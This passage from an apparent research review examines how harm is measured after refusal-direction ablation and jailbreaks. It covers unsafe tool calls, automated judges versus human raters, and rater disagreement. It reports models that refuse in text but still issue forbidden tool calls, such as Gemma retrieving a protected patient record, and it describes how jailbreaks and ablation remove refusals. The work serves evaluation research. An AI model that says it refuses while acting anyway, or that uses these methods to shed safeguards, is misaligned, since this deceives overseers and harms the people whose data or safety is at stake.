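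Human labels make a good standard here because the question is narrow. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named flaw in each program, and their agreement was almost perfect (kappa 0.94). In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, whether each of 50 programs contained any exploitable vulnerability. The engineers agreed on 33 programs (kappa 0.36) and disagreed on the other 17, mostly because one was stricter. The 90 per cent agreement in Carleo and colleagues' study was also on a narrow question. Whether a reply is harmful is at least as broad a question as whether a program is secure, so that figure is a poor guide to how well people would agree on harm.

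### Fewer flaws in programs that don't work

An edit can make a model's code look safer by making it worse, because a program that doesn't run is hard to exploit. This will appear as an improvement in a study that counts only security flaws.

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, measured both the safety and the correctness of code from edited models. They edited attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention, to make Llama-3.1-8B write safer code. On tasks prone to code injection, one edit reduced the share of flawed programs from 51 to 33 per cent. But the share of programs that worked correctly, according to GPT-4.1, also fell, from 25.5 to 9.8 per cent. When the researchers added a second direction, computed from correct and incorrect programs, 37 per cent of programs were flawed and 27.5 per cent were correct.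 These figures come from the best of many settings tried on the test questions, so they show the upper end of what the method can achieve.

The summary score multiplies the share of correct programs by the share without a detected flaw. This product equals the share of programs that are both correct and free of detected flaws only if the two properties are statistically independent. For the unedited model on the code injection tasks, the product is 12.5 per cent, but the true share could be anything from zero to 25.5 per cent.

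Lunghi and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the programs that both work and are secure. Their method passed an analyser's warnings to the model as it wrote, rather than editing the model's internals. On a set of web applications, it reduced the share of DeepSeek's programs with warnings from 34.1 to 3.6 per cent. But the share that worked and had no warnings rose only from 43.3 to 44.8 per cent, because most of the warnings disappeared from programs that no longer ran. Live attacks also succeeded less often, partly because they could no longer reach the applications. The share of programs that worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9 to 28.6 per cent.

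Carleo and colleagues found that the edited models' code was valid Python at least 93 per cent of the time. They also checked that a sample of files kept their structure. They did not test whether the programs still worked, so some of the flawed programs may have been too broken for anyone to exploit.

### Unsafe tool calls before and after an edit

Many models can now take actions using tools that developers give them, such as a function that places a trade or retrieves a patient's record. The model calls a tool by writing its name and inputs. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a refusal direction changes these calls.

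The researchers wrote 20 fixed rules, one for each tool in their test. Each rule is a few lines of code that inspect the tool call and flag it if, for example, it requests protected data, lacks the required authorisation or sends personal information to an unapproved address. The rules check only the tool call, so a change in how the model words a refusal cannot affect the score. The researchers ran five models, with and without the edit, on 200 harmful prompts with tools available. They measured verbal refusals separately, on 240 harmful prompts without tools.

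| Model | Verbal refusals | Unsafe calls | Change in unsafe calls, in points (95% interval) | Any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R-7B | 68% → 33% | 12.0% → 18.0% | +6.0 (+2 to +10) | 13.5% → 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 33% | 32.5% → 35.0% | +2.5 (−3 to +7) | 42.5% → 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% → 59% | 45.0% → 36.0% | −9.0 (−14 to −4) | 74.0% → 56.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 46.0% → 23.5% | −22.5 (−29 to −17) | 59.0% → 37.0% |
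| Gemma-3-27B | Output broken | 13.0% → 0% | −13.0 (−17 to −9) | 17.5% → 0% |

Only Command-R changed as the usual account of the refusal direction would predict, with fewer refusals and more unsafe calls. Its refusals fell by 35 points, but its unsafe calls rose by only 6. Mistral refused less, but its unsafe calls showed no clear change. Llama's refusals and unsafe calls both fell, so someone who tracked only refusals would have wrongly concluded that the edit made the model more dangerous. The edit increased Qwen's refusals.

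The edit reduced Gemma's output to degenerate text, so the model made no tool calls at all. Its result looks like the greatest success because unsafe calls fell to zero and the interval excludes chance, but Gupta and colleagues describe the result as a collapse in capability. The fixed rule gave every broken reply a perfect score, much as a keyword rule can count repetitive text as refusal.

A similar question arises for Llama and Qwen. The share of unsafe calls is the share of prompts with any call multiplied by the share of those calls that are unsafe. For Llama, this is

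0.74 × 0.61 ≈ 0.45 before the edit, and 0.565 × 0.64 ≈ 0.36 after it.

The edited Llama made fewer tool calls, and those it made were no safer. The edit could have made the model more cautious or damaged its ability to use tools. Testing on benign requests would help distinguish these explanations, but the study reports no such test for this edit, and no comparison with a random direction on tool calls. There is some reason to suspect damage. Arditi and colleagues proposed checking that removing a direction leaves a model's behaviour on harmless prompts almost unchanged, and of the five directions used here, only Command-R's passed.

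The starting rates also varied. Before any edit, Llama made unsafe calls on 29 per cent of harmful prompts in the study's main comparison, and on 45, 52 and 61 per cent in its three intervention experiments. The changes in the table are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because the researchers compared the same 200 prompts with and without the edit.

Other interventions in the study had the same limited effect. The researchers used activation patching to restore the refusal signal in tool-enabled runs to its level in ordinary chat. This prevented 24 per cent of Qwen's unsafe calls, and in most of those cases the model made no call. Amplifying the refusal direction enough to eliminate nearly all of Mistral's and Llama's unsafe calls also eliminated 87 to 90 per cent of their calls on benign requests. The researchers conclude that the direction mainly affects whether a model acts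 and has little effect on how safely it acts.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) also found, in a smaller test, that a model can stop using refusal phrases without carrying out the harmful act. Editing along the refusal direction removed refusal phrases in two of seven models. The researchers reread the 14 changed replies and found that 10 still declined or redirected the request.

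### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Unedited models can also refuse a harmful request in chat but make an unsafe call when given tools. Gupta and colleagues wrote matched versions of 384 harmful requests, with and without tools. For the requests each model refused in chat, they counted how often it made an unsafe call on the matching version. Qwen did so for 52 per cent of them, Mistral for 29, Llama for 23, Gemma for 13 and Command-R for 10. Command-R's figure is low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

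The matched versions with tools also mention those tools, so the difference in wording may account for part of the gap. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* separates the two effects more carefully. Refusals fell when the researchers just made tools available, and fell further when they asked the model to use one. The gap also appears in other models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found 219 cases across six leading models in which the model refused in text but still attempted a forbidden call, even though its instructions stressed safety. Gupta and colleagues adapted their rule-based check from that paper. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024), the unedited model refused all 28 harmful tasks in chat but completed 18 of them when it had tools.

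A model sometimes refuses a request and acts on it in the same reply. A user asked Gemma to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not do this, but the same reply contained a call for the record with the protected information included. A refusal classifier would count this reply as safe, and so might a person who read only the text.

But a flagged call is only an attempt and might accomplish nothing. Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without running them. In one example, the user had given Gemma no patient number, so the model made one up. In another, Llama entered the words "client_id" instead of the client's number. Neither call would probably have retrieved anything from a real system. *TACT-Bench* (2026) also compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in, and separately checks whether the model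 refused. In a sample of 100 safe outcomes, an automated judge found no explicit refusal in 42. These can include confusion and failed attempts as well as silent non-compliance.

Fixed rules also make mistakes. Gupta and colleagues' rules flagged 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of runs on benign requests. The paper does not report what share of unsafe calls the rules missed. A rule that flags missing or obviously false approval numbers, for instance, would miss a call with an invented but plausible one.

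### Harms that no test of this kind can reach

Testing what an edited model's output does can catch two errors that counting refusals cannot. Researchers may mistake an incapable model for a dangerous one, or take a verbal refusal as proof that nothing happened. These tests can also show that an edit broke the model, if researchers also check that it can still do ordinary tasks.

These tests require someone to specify a result in advance, which is not possible for most harmful text. For example, Liu and colleagues' edited model began an article denying climate change, and no analyser could establish whether that article would hurt anyone. The same is true of harassment, manipulation and bad medical advice, where the harm depends on who reads the text and what they do next.

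Even when the result is clear, calling it harmful is a further judgement. Carleo and colleagues wanted flawed programs to train software that finds flaws, and a teacher might want them for a class on security. The original 14-billion-parameter model refused all of these requests. Many people might call that over-refusal, but none of the studies here surveyed people on the question.

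## How well automated judges match human raters

Someone has to read an article or a threatening letter to decide whether it is harmful. A study of edited models can produce thousands of such replies, so researchers mostly use an automated judge, a classifier or language model that labels replies in place of a person. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that tried to make models produce harmful output. Thirty-nine used trained classifiers, 35 used language models as judges, 14 used lists of refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

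A judge's recall is the share of replies people call harmful that it also labels harmful. Its false positive rate is the share of replies people call not harmful that it labels harmful. The importance of the false positive rate is easy to underestimate for edited models, because an edit can produce many replies that neither refuse nor help.

### How the main kinds of judge work

Suppose a user asks for a fake charity appeal. The model doesn't refuse, but it says only that good appeals tell a moving story and make it easy to donate. This reply would be of little use to a fraudster, and judges could give it quite different scores.

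A keyword list would find no refusal phrase in it. Many early studies counted every such reply as a success for the attacker.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples differ in what their labels mean. Llama Guard 3 labels a text as safe or unsafe. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier receives a description of the requested behaviour along with the reply, and labels whether the reply is an instance of that behaviour. It would probably label the charity reply as not an instance, because the reply contains no appeal.

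Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model written instructions and ask for a yes-or-no verdict, as JailbreakBench does. This takes little work to set up, but the single verdict has to account for tone, relevance and usefulness.

A rubric asks narrower questions and combines the answers by a fixed rule. The StrongREJECT rubric computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

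where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. If the charity reply rated 0.25 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing, it would score 0.375.

A judge called JADES splits the request into sub-questions with different weights. It finds the sentences in the reply relevant to each one, scores each answer on a five-level scale and adds up the weighted scores. For the charity appeal, the sub-questions might be whether the reply invents a plausible charity (weight 0.3), tells a false story (0.3) and directs the money to the fraudster (0.4). A reply that scored 0.25 on the second and zero on the others would total 0.075, below the 0.25 needed to count as partly successful.

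### The StrongREJECT study

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of automated judges with human raters in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. Souly and colleagues suspected that many papers exaggerated how well their jailbreaks worked by counting any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success.

Researchers applied 17 jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests and collected replies from four models. Five paid labellers rated each reply from 1 (least jailbroken) to 5 (fully jailbroken), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They used the median of the five ratings as the reference to limit the effect of any one unusually strict or lenient labeller. Labelling stopped at 1,361 replies, when the $2,500 budget ran out. The researchers then scored the same replies with seven existing automated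 judges and two versions of their own.

| Judge | Average score minus human score | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword match for refusal | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| Language model asked whether the reply refuses | +0.354 | 0.407 |
| Language model asked whether the reply contains a given kind of harmful content | +0.232 | 0.291 |
| Language model rating harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.262 |
| Language model rating violations of ethical, legal or safety guidelines | +0.152 | 0.205 |
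| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT, trained scorer | −0.023 | 0.084 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 |

Counting non-refusals by keyword match overstated harm by an average of almost half the scale. Its average error was 0.580 and its net error was +0.484, so overestimates accounted for 0.532 of the average error and underestimates for only 0.048. It also ranked the jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.394 with the human one, so the jailbreaks it ranked higher tended to rank lower with people.

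Souly and colleagues found a reason for this by running 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that a jailbreak could affect only the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that did most to stop other models refusing also tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. These jailbreaks similarly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions. The results fit well with Carleo and colleagues' later distinction between willingness and ability.

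The researchers designed both their judge and the human study to measure how useful a reply is to an attacker, which gives their judge an advantage over one built to detect, say, toxic language. But that advantage doesn't explain the keyword result, because HarmBench's classifier, which other researchers built, came almost as close to the human ratings as the rubric did.

Dolphin was also one of the four models in the human study. The researchers added it because few of the jailbreaks worked on the other three, and they needed some actually harmful replies. But Dolphin's developers removed its refusals through further training, so the study contains no replies from a model with edited neurons or directions.

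### Six judges on the same replies

Papers that introduce a judge usually test it on their own data, which makes the judges hard to compare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled replies. The six are HarmBench's classifier, JailbreakBench's single verdict, the StrongREJECT rubric, JADES, JailbreakRadar and JailMeter. JailbreakRadar requires a reply to meet three criteria, and JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of a reply before judging them.

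The first set, JailbreakQR, has 400 replies from four models under five kinds of jailbreak. Three annotators labelled each reply as failed, partially successful or successful, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, was 0.823). Mu counted partial successes as successes. JADES matched the human label on 92.3 per cent of the replies, the StrongREJECT rubric on 89.5 and HarmBench's classifier on 88.3. Their F1 scores were almost the same. JailbreakBench's judge had the lowest F1, 81.2.

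The second set, JailMeter-Eva, is closer to the problem an ablation creates because it contains no refusals. Its 330 replies all came from GPT-4o mini under eight kinds of jailbreak, and human raters labeled 73 as successful. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages Mu reports.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Successes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 89.3% | 67 of 73 | 10 of 257 |
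| StrongREJECT rubric | 93.0% | 85.0% | 65 of 73 | 15 of 257 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 69.6% | 55 of 73 | 30 of 257 |

A judge that labelled every reply a failure would have scored 77.9 per cent on this set, so an accuracy of 85.5 per cent is only 7.6 points better. Mu concludes that judges that break the question into parts do better than judges that give one overall verdict. The results for JADES and StrongREJECT support this, although HarmBench's classifier also did well with a single label.

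There are several reasons to be careful with the ranking. JADES and the first dataset have the same developers, as do JailMeter and the second, so each dataset may reflect its developers' idea of a success. This is less of a concern for JADES, which came first on both. All the replies are in English. JADES and StrongREJECT differ by only seven errors on the second dataset, which could easily be chance.

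Mu also replaced the language model inside five of the six judges with the same "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B, so that the judges would not refuse to read harmful text. Using the same model makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the error rates may differ from those of the judges as other researchers use them. The study has a single author, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

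Wan and colleagues judged HarmBench's classifier less favourably. Of 1,040 replies from two Llama models under one kind of jailbreak, the first author labelled 48 as successful. The classifier missed 21 of the 48, mostly on requests for misinformation such as fake news. Llama Guard 3 missed 3, but it flagged 20 replies that the first author had not labelled as successful. Across eight judges, agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.81.

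Some of the disagreement was over what counts as harm. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 flagged it for violence, while HarmBench's classifier treated it as parody. Other differences came from the cut-off researchers chose after scoring. When a language model rated replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 per cent if scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3 per cent if only 5s did.

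### When few replies are harmful

Liu and colleagues counted only three compliant replies after removing fifty neurons from Qwen3-4B. A judge with an ordinary error rate would have trouble measuring a number that small. JailbreakBench's judge shows why. On the 330 replies, its precision (the share of flagged replies that people also called successful) was 64.7 per cent. With an F1 of 69.6 per cent, its recall must be

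recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1) = 0.696 × 0.647 / (1.294 − 0.696) ≈ 0.75.

The judge flagged 55 of the 73 successes. If those 55 make up 64.7 per cent of the replies it flagged, it flagged 85 in all, so 30 were false alarms. That gives a false positive rate of about 12 per cent, or 30 of the 257 replies that were not successes.

Now suppose an edited model gives 100 replies that don't refuse, and people would call 3 of them harmful. If t is the true share of harmful replies, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the judge reports on average

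reported share = r·t + f·(1 − t) = 0.753 × 0.03 + 0.117 × 0.97 ≈ 0.136.

The judge flags about 14 replies as harmful when only 3 are, and about 11 of the 14 are false alarms. JADES has much lower error rates but would still flag 6 or 7.

The formula has the same form as the one for keyword counts of refusals. Researchers who know both error rates can solve it for the true share:

t = (reported share − f) / (r − f) = (0.136 − 0.117) / (0.753 − 0.117) ≈ 0.03.

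This is the standard correction. It recovers exactly 3 per cent because the example treats the error rates as known, but in practice they are estimated. With 30 false alarms among 257 replies, a 95 per cent interval for f runs from about 8 to 16 per cent. At the lower end, the corrected share would be 8 per cent. At the upper end it would be negative, which is impossible, so the researchers could conclude only that the data are consistent with no harm at all. Chance variation in a sample of 100 replies adds more uncertainty.

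A judge that makes errors of this size can still detect large effects. In the hypothetical ablation at the start, either 3 or 73 of the 80 non-refusals were harmful. The same judge would label about 11 as harmful in the first case and about 56 in the second, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. An imperfect judge can therefore show that an edit produced a lot of harmful content, but it provides much weaker evidence that an edit produced almost none.

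### Agreement about refusals

Automated judges match people better on whether a reply refuses than on whether it does harm, so a high agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing what was labelled. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) collected human labels on replies from edited models, which few researchers have done. They removed a refusal direction from a copy of each of ten models and gave all 20 versions the same prompts. Two people labelled the replies to ten of the prompts, 200 replies in all, and agreed on 195.

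The only labels were "refusal" and "non-refusal". Half of the ten prompts were harmless, so a helpful answer to an ordinary question received the same label as instructions for a crime. The 195 agreements show that people can recognise a refusal, including one from an edited model, but they don't show whether the other replies were harmful.

The study also compared automated judges' refusal counts with those from the human labels. The correlation was about 0.98 for ChatGPT-5 and about 0.75 for a keyword rule. These correlations use the number of refusals from each model, so two judges could score well while disagreeing about individual replies. The keyword rule tended to count disclaimers in harmless answers as refusals. Smaller language models used as judges tended to miss refusals that were indirect or came with partial help.

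Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, compared two language-model judges with human labels on 185 replies from unedited models. Both judges agreed with the human labels more closely on refusal than on unsafe compliance. *Blind Refusal* (2026) studied requests to get around unjust or absurd rules. Its judge agreed almost perfectly with two reviewers on whether a reply helped, deflected or refused (kappa 0.89 and 0.93). It agreed with them much less closely on harm (kappa 0.56 and 0.50), which it found more often than they did.

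Percentage agreement can make an automated judge look closer to human raters on harm than it is. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model rated harm in 100 counselling dialogues and matched human annotators on 78 to 87 per cent of them, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.39. If most dialogues in a sample have the same label, a judge can often match people without distinguishing the cases well.

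More capable judges still sometimes disagree with human raters. *DailySafe* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, a very recent model, to judge conversations about everyday situations. The model's safety verdicts matched a manual audit in 269 of 300 cases (about 90 per cent). People also disagree with one another about harm, so no judge could match every rater.

### Why error rates may not carry over to edited models

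Correcting for a judge's known error rates works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new replies. A false positive rate is an average over different kinds of harmless replies, and editing the model can change which kinds it produces.

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives figures on how well GPT-4o's labels match those of human raters. The researchers edited refusals in models whose MLP blocks consist of many smaller networks, called experts. Six raters, who did not know which model or edit had produced a reply, labelled about 750 replies as refusals, full responses or non-responses (incoherent, evasive or irrelevant text). GPT-4o labelled the same replies.

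| Human label | Replies | GPT-4o labelled "full response" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 216 | 14 (6%) |
| Non-response | 147 | 56 (38%) |

By GPT-4o's labels, the unedited models produced no non-responses, but after one of the edits, non-responses made up 59 per cent of one model's output. Researchers who measured GPT-4o's false positive rate on the unedited models would get about 6 per cent. On a model whose unhelpful replies were half refusals and half non-responses, the rate would be about 22 per cent, only because the mixture of replies was different.

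Some of the 56 errors may be due to the length limit on replies, because the researchers found it hard to tell whether an unfinished reply was about to answer the request or avoid it. The label "full response" records whether a reply answers the prompt, so these labels measure harm only indirectly.

Keyword counts can look reliable on unedited models when most unsuccessful replies are refusals. In Wan and colleagues' human-labelled set, the models had refused nearly all of the requests behind the 992 unsuccessful replies, and keywords wrongly counted only 27 of those replies (under 3 per cent) as successes. But those 27 errors made up 40 per cent of the 68 replies that keywords counted as successes. An edit that stops most refusals leaves many more replies in which this kind of error can occur. After reviewing earlier comparisons, Young similarly suggests that large gaps between keyword counts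 and a GPT-4 judge's may arise only after a model is modified, because the two were close on six unmodified models.

How well an automated judge agrees with people can depend on which model wrote the reply, even when that model hasn't been edited. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, found that a GPT judge agreed with people much less on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models than on other models' replies. Two newer judges gave jailbreak success rates about 30 per cent apart on the same two models.

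Automated judges can also understate harm. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), a language model judge rated replies as safer than two human raters did, partly because it missed harmful content that was neutrally worded. A researcher who assumed that judges always overstate harm would correct such a result in the wrong direction.

### Human ratings of harm after an edit

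No published study appears to have checked an automated judge against human ratings of harm on replies from a model with edited neurons. Some evidence from models with edited directions is fairly encouraging about the judge's agreement with human raters, but only within narrow limits.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) added and removed refusal directions in several kinds of language model, including some without attention. To check their main judge, Llama Guard 3, they had two raters independently label 300 replies, many from edited models. The raters saw only the request and the reply. They recorded whether the reply gave meaningful help with the harmful request, which is close to the definition of harmful compliance. They separately recorded whether it refused and whether it was coherent.

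The raters agreed on whether a reply gave meaningful help in 89 per cent of cases (kappa 0.80). The researchers had stored Llama Guard 3's verdicts for 97 of the replies on which both raters agreed, and the judge matched the raters on 94.8 per cent of these (kappa 0.90). In all five errors, the judge classified a reply as harmful that both raters called safe. Given that kappa, roughly half of the 97 replies must have been harmful, so the judge's false positive rate was about 10 per cent. That is nearly as high as the rate for JailbreakBench's judge in the worked example, although Llama Guard 3's overall agreement with raters was much higher.

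The agreement figure probably overstates how well the judge matches human raters, because the researchers left out the 34 replies, out of 300, on which the raters reached no consensus. Those are likely to be the hard cases. The study's standard setting also limited replies to 64 tokens, or about 50 words, which is too short for many harmful answers to develop.

The judge and the human raters also differed widely in one condition, which the average doesn't show. As a control, the researchers removed a random direction from the model RWKV-6. The judge labelled 32.3 per cent of the replies harmful, but the raters found only 1 harmful reply among the 17 they labelled. The two figures cover different numbers of replies, and 1 in 17 is consistent with a true rate as high as 27 per cent, so some of the gap may be chance. If the raters are right, the judge made a nearly harmless edit look quite dangerous.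 When the researchers removed the refusal direction itself, the raters labelled 61 per cent of 28 replies harmful, so the difference between the two edits was larger by the raters' labels than by the judge's.

Two other checks involved models that researchers had changed by training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers labelled 80 replies themselves and agreed with their judge of unsafe replies 91 per cent of the time. The sample was harder than average because they had picked prompts on which the judge rated two models differently. They agreed with a second judge, which detected refusals of benign requests, only 79 per cent of the time. *RASET* (2026) compared several automated rules with the majority label of three human raters on 150 replies. The rule that best matched the raters also required a minimum quality of answer.

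Wan and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from the two Llama models they had tested with the jailbreak, and ran all eight judges on the replies. Every judge rated the edit as far more effective than the jailbreak, but for Llama 3 the difference ranged from 58 percentage points with OpenAI's moderation classifier to 91 with one of the language-model judges. The human annotator labelled only the replies to the jailbreak, so there are no human ratings of the edit to show which figure is closer to the truth.

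## What people count as a harmful or a safe reply

Researchers who check an automated judge treat the human label as the right answer. That is reasonable for a working phishing email, which nearly everyone would call harmful. People disagree much more about replies that warn, advise or help in part, and an edited model can write many of these. Any test of the human-agreement claim therefore depends on who judges the replies and what question they answer. It also matters whether a reply that people call harmful could help someone do harm.

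### How researchers measure agreement

Two raters can agree on most replies and still disagree about most of the harmful ones. Suppose each of them labels the same 100 replies and calls 10 harmful, but only 4 replies are on both lists. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, which is 88 per cent. Cohen's kappa compares this figure with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

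κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each rater flagged 10 per cent of the replies at random, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent of them. The observed agreement of 88 per cent therefore gives a kappa of (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33, which is low.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Roughly, it is

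ICC = (variation between replies) / (variation between replies + variation between raters + leftover error).

An ICC of 1 means the raters gave identical scores, and an ICC near 0 means a score depends almost entirely on who gave it or on chance.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how well experts with a shared rubric agree when they rate AI replies about mental health. They wrote prompts that described symptoms of low, moderate or high severity, some openly and some indirectly, and collected 90 replies from each of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists rated every reply on eight factors covering safety and quality.

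The psychiatrists' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as the lowest acceptable value. Even on the factor they agreed on most, differences between the replies accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in scores. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage, and least about replies on attention deficit disorder.

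Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so carelessness alone does not explain the disagreement. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches to their work, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. For instance, a psychiatrist who puts safety first might want the model to give a crisis line at once, while one who prioritizes engagement might worry that this would end the conversation.

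Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the scores can't resolve such differences. This is partly right. The average of k raters has a reliability of

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC),

so if 0.295 is the figure for a single rater, ten psychiatrists would bring it to about 0.8. For the worst factor, it would take about 42. More raters would therefore produce a stable average, but it would be an average of different standards, and perhaps one that no psychiatrist holds. Researchers would still have to decide whose standard should count.

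The low figures may also be partly due to the replies. If all four models answered with similar care, their replies varied little, which lowers the ICC. Replies from edited models vary more, from plain refusals to full instructions, so raters may find them easier to tell apart. Bosco and Srinivasan's two raters agreed well on such replies. But similarity between replies wouldn't explain a gap of 1.69 points between two people who rated the same text.

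### Who the raters are

Most safety labels come from a handful of people per item. An early exception was DICES, a 2023 dataset built to study how much safety judgments depend on who makes them. *SimBench* (2025) describes one part of it as containing 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. About 70 people judged each final reply, out of 173 raters from the United States and India, with balanced numbers of men and women. Jafari and colleagues summarise the main finding as substantial disagreement between demographic groups.

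Later work suggests that demographic differences are real but easy to overstate. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), researchers used DICES to train a model to imitate the majority label of each demographic group, then compared the rules the groups seemed to follow. Many of the rules that appeared in only one group were different ways of reaching the same verdict. The researchers do not claim that a person's identity causes their views on safety.

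*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much people differ in what they judge harmful. The study recruited 100 people online and asked each to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible), using their own values. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline.

| What the statistical model used to predict a rating | Share of the variation it explained |
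|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as whether it involves crime or self-harm | 27.3% |
| The rater's background and psychological traits | 2.3% |
| The same traits and combinations of them | 6.9% |

People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own, though some did in combination with the prompt's subject. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation came from the prompts. A researcher who knows a rater's age, politics and education can predict little about that person's rating of a borderline prompt. Recruiting a balanced panel helps prevent systematic bias, but two people with the same background may disagree.

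These people rated requests rather than replies, so their ratings bear on whether a model *should* have refused, which is the harder half of the claim about human agreement. They disagreed most about prompts of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about academic findings on self-harm. For prompts like this, there may be no majority strong enough to call a refusal right or wrong.

The make-up of a small panel can change which AI-generated images it judges harmful. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels of five raters drawn from different groups. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that panels of other raters passed. For explicit and violent images, the raters' age made no large difference. If the same holds for text, the choice of panel would matter more for a study of stereotypes than for one of weapons.

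Small groups can also make individual differences look like group differences. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) includes an image that a model made when asked for a stubbed toe with "nothing gory". Scores ranged from "mostly not harmful" to "completely harmful", and the paper lists them by combination of ethnicity, age group and gender. But only 25 people rated the image, so each combination probably contained about one person.

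### What question the raters answer

The raters in DICES judged whether a reply was unsafe for any reason, including bias and misinformation. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewers rated only the risk of enabling harm. A reply that insulted the user but contained no useful information would be unsafe under the first instruction and safe under the second, so the two studies' ratings measure different things.

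Small changes in wording can affect scores even from the same raters. *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of images, used separate questions for harm to the rater and harm to other people. Latinx raters averaged 0.81 for harm to themselves and 1.20 for harm to others. Women gave higher scores than men on both questions, and this difference hardly changed when researchers excluded 350 images with sexual or gender-related content.

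People probably agree more about harm when they are asked narrow questions, as reviewers did when looking for security flaws in code. They should answer "Does this reply contain steps that would help someone commit the fraud?" more consistently than "Is this reply harmful?", but the narrower question misses any other kind of harm.

When people rate how harmful a reply to a harmful request is, content seems to matter much more than style. In *Speak Easy* (Chan, Ri and colleagues, 2025), 20 annotators assessed 160 variants of ten replies. Informativeness had the largest effect on the harm ratings (a coefficient of 0.45), followed by actionability, meaning clear steps to follow (0.11). Coherence (0.01) and conciseness (0.00) hardly mattered.

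### When a refusal is not the safest reply

If people judge harm by what a reply contains, a plain refusal should be about as safe as a reply can get. But a model trained to refuse isn't always the safest model, because the replies it gives when it doesn't refuse can be harmful. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, was asked how to remotely ignite a material used in fireworks. It refused when the wording sounded suspicious but answered in full when the same question sounded like a technical exercise.

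OpenAI's response was the safe-completion training that it used for GPT-5. During this training, one automated grader scores the safety of each reply and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A seriously unsafe reply gets no credit, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little credit because it is safe but unhelpful. A refusal that includes a reason and a lawful way to reach the user's goal can get a lot of credit.

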